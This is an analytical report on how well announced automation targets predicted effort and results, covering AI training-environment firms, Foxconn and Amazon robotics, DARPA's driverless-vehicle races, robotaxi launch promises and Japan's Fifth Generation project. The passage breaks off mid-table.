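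Deeptune, another maker of training environments, raised $43 million in March 2026, nearly five times as much as Mechanize raised the following month. Fortune (2026) reports that its simulations cover the work of accountants and customer support staff as well as engineers who keep software running. The catalogue in Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* includes environments for office programs and business workflows as well as several for coding. Mechanize announced the broadest aim but stayed with software, while some of its competitors also covered other work, so ranking the companies by the breadth of their stated aims would not have correctly predicted which covered the widest range of work.

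### AI research first, and the rest later

A company could also concentrate on software because it wants to automate everything. If AI can do AI research, it may find better training methods much faster than people. Those methods could produce systems that learn other jobs with little special training. In that case, building a simulated law office today would waste money.

OpenAI's target of an automated researcher fits this reasoning. So does Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to found in 2026. It plans to automate machine-learning research first, then move on to hardware engineering, clean energy and drug discovery, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup*. On this view, a narrow focus does not imply a lack of interest in everything else.

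Mechanize does not fit this argument well, because its founders started from nearly the opposite belief. They bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". That belief should have led them to start with common jobs such as bookkeeping and customer service, but they also started with computing. Companies that disagree about why to automate work have all started in the same place, and checkable results, plentiful data and willing buyers explain this better than either theory does.

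In reply, the founders (Erdil and colleagues) argue that software engineering may be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated. Agents can write code early on, but replacing an engineer completely means handling vague requests, planning, and working with colleagues, and a system that could do all this could do nearly any job at a computer. Mechanize does build some of these skills into its tasks, which is at least a step from programming towards office work in general. The company favours tasks in which a model has to question a simulated colleague, and it counts it as a failure if the model settles an important design question without asking anyone.

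The reply is reasonable, but it also means that almost no evidence could count against the aim. For years, a company working towards automating all jobs by starting with software would look just like one that had settled for selling coding tasks. Observers could tell them apart only later, when coding agents were good enough that the first company started hiring accountants and nurses to design its tasks.

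How well the benchmark shares predict which jobs AI will eventually do depends on whether skills carry over from one kind of work to another. In 2025 the founders thought that reinforcement learning produced models that were very good at the narrow tasks they had practised and much worse at others, though they expected richer environments to fix this. If they are right about the fix, the shares are a poor guide, because progress in software will carry over to the work of lawyers and managers. If skills carry over poorly, each field will need its own environments and graders. Only 0.3% of benchmark examples involve legal work, which would then be a reason to expect slower progress there, however often companies say that they mean to automate everything.

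## Replacing factory and warehouse workers at Foxconn and Amazon

Mechanize wants to automate work that other companies pay for, while Amazon and Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, have set numerical goals for replacing their own labour. Their goals ought to be more reliable than Mechanize's, because both companies control the workplaces, know what their workers cost and would keep any savings, but Foxconn missed its goal by a huge margin. Amazon's goals come from internal documents, and their deadlines have not yet passed.

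### Foxconn's million robots

Terry Gou, Foxconn's founder, announced the goal at a workers' dance party on 29 July 2011. He said Foxconn had 10,000 robots and would have 300,000 the next year and one million in three years, according to iClarified's *Foxconn to Replace Workers With 1 Million Robots* (2011), which relays a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The robots would do simple, routine work such as spraying, welding and assembling.

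Foxconn's written statement after the speech was more careful. It confirmed that robots would do simple assembly work and said staff would move "up the value chain", but gave no number of robots, according to International Business Times' *Foxconn to use more robots*. Gou later repeated the first step, saying Foxconn would make about 1,000 robots a day during 2012 without cutting any jobs, according to wchung's *Foxconn to Add 300,000 Robots Without Layoffs*. By November 2011, the timeline had grown from three years to between three and five, and Foxconn was talking of replacing 500,000 workers, The Christian Science Monitor's *Huge employer in China makes big step toward robots* reported.

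Outsiders had good reason to doubt Foxconn's figure of a million robots. The world had 1,035,016 industrial robots at the time, so Foxconn was proposing to nearly double the total. Huddleston (2014) later reported that each robot cost up to $25,000, and at that price a million would have cost $25 billion.

Ren Luo, a Taiwanese robotics professor, argued in NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots* that each robot needs at least ten engineers, from design to maintenance, so Foxconn would need ten million engineers for a million robots. That ratio was far too high. Amazon now runs over a million robots, though simpler ones, with about 1.58 million employees of all kinds. But Luo was right that Foxconn could not deploy a million robots in three years.

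In July 2014, when the original three years were up, Gou expected about 10,000 of Foxconn's own "Foxbots" to start work on the iPhone 6. By 2016 the company had about 40,000 industrial robots, according to the South China Morning Post's *Foxconn hits bumps in road to full automation*. That is 4% of the goal, even though Foxconn had given itself two extra years.

If Foxconn had only 40,000 robots in 2016, it probably had no more than that at the end of 2012, or about 13% of the 300,000 that Gou had promised by then. A forecaster who could get a robot count from the company would have known after 18 months that it was going to miss its target of a million robots.

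By 2016, Foxconn also had hundreds of thousands of other pieces of automated equipment. Some analysts had predicted in 2011 that it would concentrate on such equipment instead of robots. Counting this equipment would bring Foxconn much closer to a million, but Gou had said "robots", and his starting count of 10,000 presumably excluded other equipment.

Foxconn had about a million employees in mainland China in both 2011 and 2016. The largest reported cut was at one factory, where the company removed 60,000 jobs in 2016 after automating many of the tasks, according to Fudzilla. That is 12% of the 500,000 workers it had said it would replace. Some of the affected workers may have stayed with the company, since Foxconn said it was training employees for research, process control and quality control.

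### Why people kept assembling phones

By 2016 Foxconn had automated up to 70% of its mechanical processes. Assembly was one of the three tasks Gou had named in his speech, but machines could do only about 5% of the tasks on the assembly line. Dai Chia-peng, who ran the company's automation programme, told the South China Morning Post that machines could not match workers' hand-eye coordination, and that replacing the workers would take "a breakthrough in innovation".

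The other obstacle was economic. Dai said that smartphones' life cycles kept getting shorter, so a fully automated line wasn't worth the cost. For example, if a $25,000 robot saves $10,000 a year in wages (an invented figure), it pays for itself in two and a half years, provided it keeps doing the same job. If a new phone comes out every year and the robot needs new tools, programming and testing each time, it may never earn back its cost, whereas a person can learn the new task quickly. Foxconn found ways to move existing robots to new tasks, but Dai said this took trial and error.

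Foxconn replaced its target of a million robots with a more modest one. Robotics and Automation News (2017) reported that Foxconn planned to automate its factories fully in three phases and hoped to reach 30% automation by 2020. Only the 30% goal had a date, and it is unclear from the report whether this meant 30% of tasks, production lines or output. Foxconn's own figures for 2016 ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the kind of work.

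### The goals in Amazon's documents

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon's robotics team. According to GeekWire, the team expected automation to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 over about a decade. These are jobs Amazon would otherwise have had to add as it grew, so avoiding them would not require dismissing anyone.

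The documents also included a goal of automating 75% of operations. GeekWire reports that the goal is for 2033, but Chain Store Age calls it Amazon's "ultimate goal" and mentions no deadline. It is safer to treat the 75% as an undated goal and the avoided hires as the dated targets.

Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, has about 1,000 robots and in 2024 employed about 25% fewer people than it would have needed without them. EMARKETER reports that Amazon expected to need only half as many there in 2026 and planned to copy the design at about 40 more sites by 2027. Nusca (2025), in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, puts the expected saving at about 30 cents per item. TRT World's *Amazon bets on ‘cobots’* gives a total saving of $12.6 billion for 2025 to 2027.

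Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete and misleading picture. Its spokesperson told Blaze News that thousands of documents circulate inside the company, "each with varying degrees of accuracy and timeliness", and that the ones in question appeared to reflect the view of one team. However, the idea seems to have spread well beyond one team, since EMARKETER also reports that executives told the board in 2024 that Amazon could keep its US headcount roughly flat while doubling its product sales by 2033.

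### How far Amazon has got

Foxconn's goal was easy to score because anyone with access can count robots. The number of people Amazon avoided hiring has to be estimated from how many it would have hired with its old methods. Only Amazon can make that estimate, and it could later revise it.

| | Foxconn | Amazon, first target | Amazon, second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 million robots, up from 10,000 | 160,000 hires avoided | 600,000 hires avoided |
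| Deadline | Mid-2014 | 2027 | 2033 |
| Share reached | At most about 4% in 2014; 4% in 2016 | No public figure | No public figure |
| Yearly pace the goal required | 330,000 robots | About 53,000 hires avoided, 2025–2027 | About 73,000 hires avoided, 2028–2033 |
| Actual yearly pace | About 6,000 robots up to 2016 | No public figure | Not yet applicable |

In 2016 Foxconn could make about 10,000 Foxbots a year. At that rate it would have needed another 96 years to reach a million.

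Staffing at Shreveport allows a rough check on Amazon's first target of avoiding 160,000 hires. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told GeekWire that the site had added about 2,500 roles. If that is its whole staff, and 25% fewer than it would otherwise have needed, the site has avoided about 830 hires, or 0.5% of the target. If Shreveport and 40 other sites of the same size each halved their staffing needs, they would together avoid about 68,000 hires, less than half of the target. Either the new sites must be much bigger or Amazon also expects to avoid many hires in the rest of its network.

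The executives' statement to the board is easier to test, because it requires output per worker to double in the nine years from 2024, or grow about 8% a year. This figure is approximate because Amazon's roughly 1.2 million US employees include office staff. Amazon says its newest warehouses are about 25% more productive, which equals about three years of the required growth, but only at those sites.

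Amazon plans to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holiday season, 20% more than in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season*. This seems to conflict with a plan to flatten hiring. However, the same article mentions that the parcel company UPS has been carrying less for Amazon, so Amazon may need more people to make its own deliveries.

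International Business Times UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that staff at Amazon's highly automated warehouse in Tracy, California, grew from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023 to over 3,000. Amazon attributes most of this growth to demand, and a new warehouse adds people as it fills up. The growth doesn't contradict Amazon's target of avoiding hires, since the company could hire heavily and still need fewer people than it would have without robots. For the same reason, a forecaster would do better to predict US headcount and product sales in 2033 than the number of hires avoided.

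Average staff per Amazon facility has fallen to its lowest in 16 years, which seems to support the plan. But Del Rey points out in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (2025) that Amazon has been opening small delivery stations, which employ fewer people anyway.

Progress towards 75% automation is even harder to judge. By mid-2025, robots had "assisted" three-quarters of Amazon's deliveries worldwide, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Mulls Plan Automate 600K Warehouse Jobs*. A delivery presumably counts as assisted even if a robot only carried a shelf to a worker who did everything else, so this figure doesn't show that Amazon has reached its goal.

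### Buying robots and doing research

A company that aims to replace workers can buy or build more machines of a kind that already works, or it can research machines that can do new tasks, so a forecaster of research effort needs to know which approach the company is taking.

In November 2011, Foxconn broke ground on research and manufacturing facilities for robots in Taiwan. Tobe (2011), in *Foxconn to mass produce their own robots*, reports a cost of $223 million and about 2,000 jobs. By October 2016, according to AppleInsider, Foxconn was building its robots in-house except for some components, such as servo motors and speed reducers. About 1,200 people worked on Foxbots, which could do more than 20 kinds of manufacturing task.

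The $223 million was a real effort, but it was less than 1% of what a million robots would have cost. The South China Morning Post also reported that Foxconn was using a lull in robot buying to develop its own machines, partly to sell to other manufacturers, so its research continued while its progress towards the million slowed. Gou's speech was therefore a correct sign that Foxconn would do robotics research, but as a forecast of the number of robots it was wrong by a factor of 25.

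Amazon began by buying a research company, Kiva Systems, which made robots that carry shelves to workers. It paid $775 million in 2012 and then stopped supplying Kiva's other customers, according to Dr. Web's *Amazon Robotics*. The same article reports that the unit's patent portfolio has since grown 28-fold. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because companies also file them to obstruct rivals, but growth on that scale suggests Amazon did substantial research of its own after the purchase.

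In mid-2025 Amazon deployed its millionth robot, reaching the number that Gou had promised for 2014. This is good evidence that Amazon can manufacture robots and run a large fleet, but it doesn't show how much research the company does. Most of the machines move shelves or packages in controlled spaces, as BTW Media points out, and Amazon could add another 100,000 without inventing anything. Useful research also doesn't have to add robots. Amazon's DeepFleet AI model, which directs robot traffic, cut the robots' travel time by 10%, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

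Amazon's hardest research problem, handling many different small objects, is similar to the one that stopped Foxconn. Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, picks items from shelves and stows them. In a picking trial, 90.9% of its attempts to extract an item succeeded, but it didn't attempt every request. It completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received (about 71.5%), and people had to do the rest. In 2025 Vulcan worked in only a couple of facilities, and only on the top and bottom shelves. Picking and stowing are two of the most common jobs in Amazon's warehouses, so progress on them probably matters more to the 2033 target than the number of robots does.

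Such projects can fail quickly. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, in October 2025, the day after the New York Times report. By February 2026 it had stopped using the system, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), though Amazon says it will keep using the underlying technology. *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit* (Thubron) attributes the failure to high manufacturing costs and a ceiling-mounted design that was complicated to install.

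Weeks later Amazon cut at least 100 jobs in its robotics unit while still calling robots a "strategic priority". This is weak evidence of lower effort, since the company had just cut about 10% of its corporate staff. It has also been adding factories in Texas and Indiana to build robots, according to *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026), an article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos. These factories may do little research.

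### Internal plans and public statements

An internal plan should be more accurate than a speech, because the company isn't using it to impress investors or reassure staff. Amazon's internal documents are direct evidence of this difference, since GeekWire reports that they advised employees to avoid the words "automation" and "A.I." and to prefer "cobot" (short for collaborative robot). Brady's public remarks took much the same approach. If a company has decided to describe its robots as helpers whatever they do, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from its public descriptions.

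Brady had also told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 employees would not end up with fewer as robots spread. This can be consistent with the plan for Shreveport, because the documents compare staffing for similar volumes of goods, while Brady assumed that robots would bring more orders. If a site needs half as many people per order but handles twice as many orders, its staff stays the same.

Internal plans are also biased. A robotics team competes for funding within the company, so it has a reason to promise large savings, as Gou did to promise a million robots. Leaks are selective, because people rarely leak dull documents and newspapers rarely print them. Insiders can also be wrong. Del Rey reported some years ago that Amazon teams had warned of running out of people to hire, yet the company now expects to find 300,000 for one holiday season. The warning may still have been useful if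 it led Amazon to raise pay or automate faster.

Outside estimates only partly support the documents. The investment bank Morgan Stanley said that 40 robotic warehouses by 2027 fitted its own forecast. It had earlier estimated savings of $2 billion to $4 billion a year by 2027, close to the documents' average of $4.2 billion a year. It then raised its estimate to as much as $10 billion using Amazon's figure of 160,000 avoided hires, so the higher estimate isn't independent evidence for that figure.

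Amazon's documents are much better evidence of effort than Gou's speech. They specify sites, dates and savings per item, and executives apparently took the main conclusion to the board, whose members can hold them to it. But Amazon also had 13 years of experience with warehouse robots by 2025, so its plans might have been more realistic than Foxconn's even if it had announced them in a speech. Internal documents have less of an advantage as evidence of whether Amazon will reach the 2033 target. The robotics team knows better than anyone how Vulcan performs today, but it cannot know when a robot will be able to pick nearly everything a person can.

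## Driverless vehicles, from a goal in US law to company launch dates

Foxconn and Amazon set goals for their own workplaces. In October 2000 the US Congress set the Army a goal of making a third of its new combat vehicles unmanned within 15 years. The Army fell far short, but the research that followed the goal helped create today's driverless taxis. The companies that took up developing driverless vehicles then announced their own launch dates, most of which have now passed.

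### One third of the Army's combat vehicles

The U.S. Congress set the goal in section 220 of *Public Law 106-398*, which includes the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001. The goal was for a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. Remotely controlled vehicles would count, so the Army could meet the goal without vehicles that drove themselves.

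Congress defined operational ground combat vehicles as those that the Army acquired through its Future Combat System (FCS), so the Army's thousands of existing vehicles did not count. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009) describes the FCS as a planned family of 14 manned and unmanned systems that would replace the Abrams tank and the Bradley fighting vehicle. If the Army bought only a few FCS vehicles, a handful of robots would meet the one-third goal, and if it bought none, the goal would not apply to any vehicles.

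Section 220 required the Pentagon to report by 31 January 2001 on its planned demonstrations, their funding, and each service's strategy for buying unmanned vehicles, with costs up to 2030. It set no penalty for missing the goal. It also reserved $100 million for joint programmes between the services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). This money had to cover aircraft as well as ground vehicles, and was less than 1% of the $10.9 billion the act authorised for defence-wide research.

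Far more money was due to go through FCS. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the Army would have asked Congress for over $50 billion by the time it decided on production in 2013, but this sum included the crewed vehicles and the communications network. The goal also redirected an existing programme rather than starting a new one. The Army and DARPA had already agreed to develop FCS when Congress set the goal, and Congress asked for a plan to add more unmanned technology to it.

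In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced a drastic restructuring of FCS that cancelled its manned vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*. The Army tried to save the programme's autonomous navigation system by fitting it to a different robot, meant partly for dealing with roadside bombs, but cancelled both the system and the robot in 2011. Before the deadline, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the Army would fall well short of the target. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*.

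The Army had no fleet of FCS combat vehicles in 2015, so nobody can calculate the share that Congress had in mind. A forecaster scoring the goal would have to use the Army's whole fleet instead, and by that measure the goal failed almost completely.

### DARPA's prize races

DARPA had funded research on an autonomous vehicle in the 1980s, but by 2003 only a few groups were working on the problem, and their prototypes often moved very slowly. DARPA explains in its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) that the 2015 goal influenced its decision to hold a prize race for driverless ground vehicles. Given the "aggressive timeline", it thought a race would be the quickest and most cost-effective way to attract new researchers.

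This is unusually direct evidence that a dated goal changed how an organisation did research. DARPA was writing to Congress, which had set the goal and authorised DARPA to award prizes, so it had some reason to flatter its readers. But the race suited the deadline better than DARPA's usual approach of funding a few expert groups for years. DARPA also went further than Congress by requiring vehicles to drive themselves.

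| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of roads in a mock city, with traffic |
| Entrants | 106 applied, 15 qualified | 195 applied, 23 started | 35 semi-finalists, 11 finalists |
| Finishers | None | Five, four of them within the 10-hour limit | Six |
| Winner | None (the best car went 7.4 miles) | Stanford, in 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon, in just over 4 hours |
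| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

The 2004 race went badly. Two of the 15 teams withdrew before the start, and four more never got out of the starting area, including one whose vehicle circled the wrong way. Carnegie Mellon's car led until it veered off a mountain road and got stuck. DARPA still called the event a success, because its stated goals were to attract new people and speed up research, and did not include having a vehicle finish. The next race supported that judgment.

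In October 2005, 19 months later, all but one of the 23 starters beat the previous year's best distance. DARPA (2006) attributes the improvement largely to software, since all the vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford's team had taken the same view and focused on programs that could learn to recognise drivable ground.

The 2007 race was closer to ordinary driving. Cars had to merge, pass, park and deal with junctions at a former air force base in California, the mock city described by MIT Technology Review (2007). Judges carried copies of the state's driving handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Six cars finished, which DARPA considered an astounding feat.

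The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million plus the prize, a tiny fraction of the planned spending on FCS. But most of the research effort was outside DARPA's budget. The agency barred teams from charging their expenses to government contracts, so they relied on sponsors such as Volkswagen and Intel. The semi-finalists' teams also included more than 1,000 people who gave up much of their own time.

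Looking back after ten years, DARPA (2014) cited military projects still under way, including a driverless truck for the Marine Corps, and rapidly spreading commercial uses. By then, Google had the best-known project.

### From the races to Google

Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in the 2005 DARPA challenge, started Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. It soon included Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, and Anthony Levandowski, whose team built a self-balancing motorcycle for the 2004 challenge but withdrew before the start. DARPA's evaluators still listed such motorcycles among the noteworthy technologies. Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on Stanford's 2007 car, later became Waymo's co-chief executive.

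Google's rivals drew on the same people. Bryan Salesky led the software work on Carnegie Mellon's 2007 car and then worked at Google before he co-founded Argo AI, the start-up that Ford backed. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, had taken part in the 2004 race as a student. The people leading these companies had similar training and many of the same ideas about how to build a driverless car. The similar dates that several of the companies announced were therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would have been.

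The congressional goal thus contributed to a success Congress had not asked for. Without the races, Google might still have started its project, but it would have had far fewer experienced people to hire.

### Five promises with dates

The table lists some of the best-known company targets. A result counts here only if nobody in the car was supervising it.

| Promise | Deadline | Spending on the programme | Outcome | Delay |
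|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within a number of years you "can count on one hand" | September 2017 | $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years |
| Ford, August 2016: a high-volume, fully autonomous car with no steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing | 2021 | $4 billion planned up to 2023, including $1 billion for Argo | Argo closed in October 2022 | Never met |
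| General Motors, November 2017: Cruise will launch a commercial robotaxi service at scale in dense cities | 2019 | More than $10 billion | Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in June 2022; General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024 | 2.5 years to the first paid rides; never at the promised scale |
| Tesla, October 2016: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Not reported separately | Tesla did not make the drive in 2017 or for years afterwards | At least 8 years |
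| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Not reported separately | About 1,300 in December 2026 | Almost 6 years so far |

Whether Google was late depends on whether supervised rides count as "experiencing" a self-driving car. Members of the public began taking rides near Phoenix in April 2017, five months before the deadline, with a Waymo employee at the wheel in case something went wrong.

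Ford would also look much better by this standard. In December 2021, just within the deadline, Argo's cars began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami with safety drivers. But Ford had promised a car without a steering wheel, which rules out a safety driver. Ten months after the Miami launch, Ford and Volkswagen, Argo's other main backer, closed the company, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself.

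Cruise succeeded in running driverless taxis, but the service did not last. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis 14 months later, citing the time and money needed to expand the business. A 2017 forecast that Cruise would run a driverless service by 2022 would have been correct, but an investor who relied on it could still have lost a lot of money.

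Tesla promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Elon Musk, its chief executive, expected owners to add their own cars to the company's fleet, so that a software update could turn cars already on the road into taxis. At the shareholders' meeting in December 2026, he still described this as a future arrangement and gave no launch date, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in his pay package.

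### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead. It provides over 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Its fleet has 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), so each vehicle averages about 16 rides a day. Nobody sits at the wheel, though remote staff can advise a car when its software cannot determine what to do.

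Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in 10 to 12 cars with safety monitors on board. It counts its driverless mileage from 22 January 2026. Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that by December Tesla's service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area its cars still carry a human safety driver, because Tesla lacks a permit to run them without one.

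Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, gives an estimate of about 1,300 Tesla robotaxis, or 0.13% of a million. The Texas register listed more Tesla vehicles in mid-November, 1,507 against Waymo's 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla therefore leads Waymo in registered vehicles in Texas, while Waymo's national fleet is more than three times as big as Tesla's.

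The 10 million miles in Kothari's headline may also include supervised driving, since Tesla did not say whether they do. Tesla reported 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October in its safety report, covered in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). To reach 10 million driverless miles by 2 December, all 1,300 cars would have had to average nearly 120 miles a day for six and a half weeks. That is possible for a busy taxi, but the fleet was smaller for much of the period, so the total probably includes some supervised miles. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

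Driverless service can also shrink. On 11 November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It was still working on a fix when it recalled its vehicles later that month (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Someone who had scored "driverless taxis on freeways" as achieved in October would have had to reverse the score in November.

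Both companies have kept setting dates, with mixed results. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February and planned to launch in 20 new cities during 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If its 15 cities in November include those six, it had added nine, less than half its target. It was also preparing to open in more than a dozen others, so it may be only months late.

Musk claimed in July 2025 that Tesla's service would reach half of the US population by the end of the year. CarScoops (2026) reported in January that it still covered only Austin, apart from Bay Area cars with human drivers. That month Tesla announced an expansion to seven new cities, including Dallas, Houston and Phoenix. Its eight cities in December include Austin, so it has added as many as it announced. But Phoenix is not one of them, and the blog Live in the Future reports that the original deadline was the end of June.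 The blog also cites Reuters' finding that the service in several new cities avoided the busy centres. Whether the expansion counts as a success could therefore depend on whether it is judged by the number of cities, by which cities were added or by the date.

### Delay as a measure of error

Delay is useful for comparing forecasts of very different things, but a three-year delay is proportionally larger for a two-year forecast than for a five-year one. To account for this, the calculation below divides the time each company took by the time it had allowed itself. For Tesla, it uses the start of any driverless service, which is a far easier test than a million cars.

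| | Time promised | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: driverless rides for the public | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Cruise: paid driverless rides | 2.1 years | 4.5 years | 2.2 |
| Tesla: any driverless service | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 4.0 |

The shortest forecast was the least accurate, even on the lenient test, although a company two years from a launch would be expected to know what work remains. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to trust a date just because it is near. Psychologists' work on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to go faster than similar ones have, is another reason to expect launch dates to be too early.

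These three delays average about three and a half years. That understates how wrong the companies were, because it leaves out Ford, which never launched, and Tesla's million robotaxis, which are at least six years late and could end up much later. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They know only a minimum survival time for those patients, but leaving them out would make average survival look too short.

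A delay in years has no meaning for an abandoned goal. Describing the Army's goal as 11 years late would wrongly imply that the Army is still working towards it. It is better to report both the share of goals that an organisation eventually reached and the delay among those it did reach. Of the five company promises, only Google's has clearly come true as stated.

### Whether dates predicted spending, and spending success

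All of these companies spent heavily on driverless cars, or at least worked on them for many years, so real effort accompanied their launch dates. But the dates were a poor guide to how much each company spent. General Motors put more than twice as much into Cruise as Ford planned to spend on its whole programme, though both promised a robotaxi service within about five years.

Companies usually announced launch dates after they had begun investing. Google had been funding its project for three years when its co-founder Sergey Brin made his prediction in 2012, and General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, the year before it announced a launch for 2019. These dates were mostly signs of work already under way. Ford's target is more likely to have led to spending, since the company announced its 2021 car six months before it invested in Argo, though it may already have been planning that investment.

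Spending was a poor predictor of success. Waymo raised more than $11 billion from its parent company Alphabet and outside investors between 2020 and 2024, and General Motors spent a similar amount on Cruise. Waymo now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, while Cruise has closed. Some of Waymo's funding was also a result of its success, since investors put in $5.6 billion in 2024, when it had already carried paying passengers without drivers for years.

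A large budget seems necessary. No company has built a big driverless taxi service in the United States without a parent company or investors able to put in billions, so a forecaster could reasonably dismiss a small firm's promise to do it alone. Among the rich companies, patience probably mattered more than the amount spent. Alphabet funded its project for more than a decade before the service grew large, whereas Ford stopped a year after its deadline. Luck mattered too, because Cruise might still be operating if the October 2023 accident had not happened.

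The table of promises also leaves out every company that never announced a date. Apple worked on a car in secret for about ten years, reportedly spent more than $10 billion, about as much as General Motors, and cancelled the project in February 2024 without ever publicly promising to sell one. A forecaster who looked only for public goals would have missed it, as with Meta's early work on AGI. Small firms that announced a date, ran out of money and closed are also missing, because few people remember their promises. Including them would make a date look like much weaker evidence of heavy spending.

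A fairer test would start from a list of companies that does not depend on their announcements. California has one, because since 2014 companies have needed a state permit to test autonomous cars on its public roads. Apple obtained a permit in 2017, so anyone who checked the list that year would have known that Apple was working on self-driving technology, although it had set no public goal.

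## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American reply

In 1981, Japan's trade ministry announced a "Fifth Generation" of computers. The US Congress approved DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative largely because it feared falling behind Japan. In the 1980s, the initiative funded a driverless vehicle, about 20 years before DARPA's prize races. Both countries' programmes ended more than 30 years ago, so researchers can now compare their goals with the money that followed and the results.

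### What Japan announced

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) unveiled the Fifth Generation project in October 1981 and started it the next year. Engineers had named earlier generations of computers after their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips with huge numbers of transistors. The fifth was to differ in how it worked, storing knowledge and reasoning with it by using many processors at once.

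Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the American programme, describes the Japanese promise as machines capable of human intelligence. MITI's technical goals were narrower. Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, wrote in an overview reprinted in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) that the goal was to build, after ten years of research, a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second.

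That unit comes from logic programming. Instead of telling the computer what steps to take, as in most programming languages, the programmer writes down facts and rules and then asks a question. The computer searches for a chain of rules that proves an answer. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Yumi's grandparent is Aiko. Each use of a rule is roughly one inference. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, estimated that the logic machines of 1983 made about 10,000 inferences per second. By that estimate, MITI wanted a machine 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

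Furukawa's list of goals has no such numbers for translation, speech or expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), though these were what excited outsiders. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Japan's need for machine translation was the main reason for the project. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, one of the project's evaluators, complained that the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the final targets (Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*). Whether a forecaster counts the project as a success depends heavily on whether they score it against that vision or the final targets.

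### What the project spent

MITI did not fix the budget in advance. According to its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran the project, planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and its funding was to depend on its results. MITI also had to negotiate funding with the Ministry of Finance each year. A forecaster in 1982 therefore had a schedule and a hardware target, but no funding commitment to compare with actual spending.

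| Fiscal years | Purpose | Total, billion yen | Average per year, billion yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technology | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1985–88 | Parts of the system | 22 | 5.5 |
| 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 | 7.0 |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |
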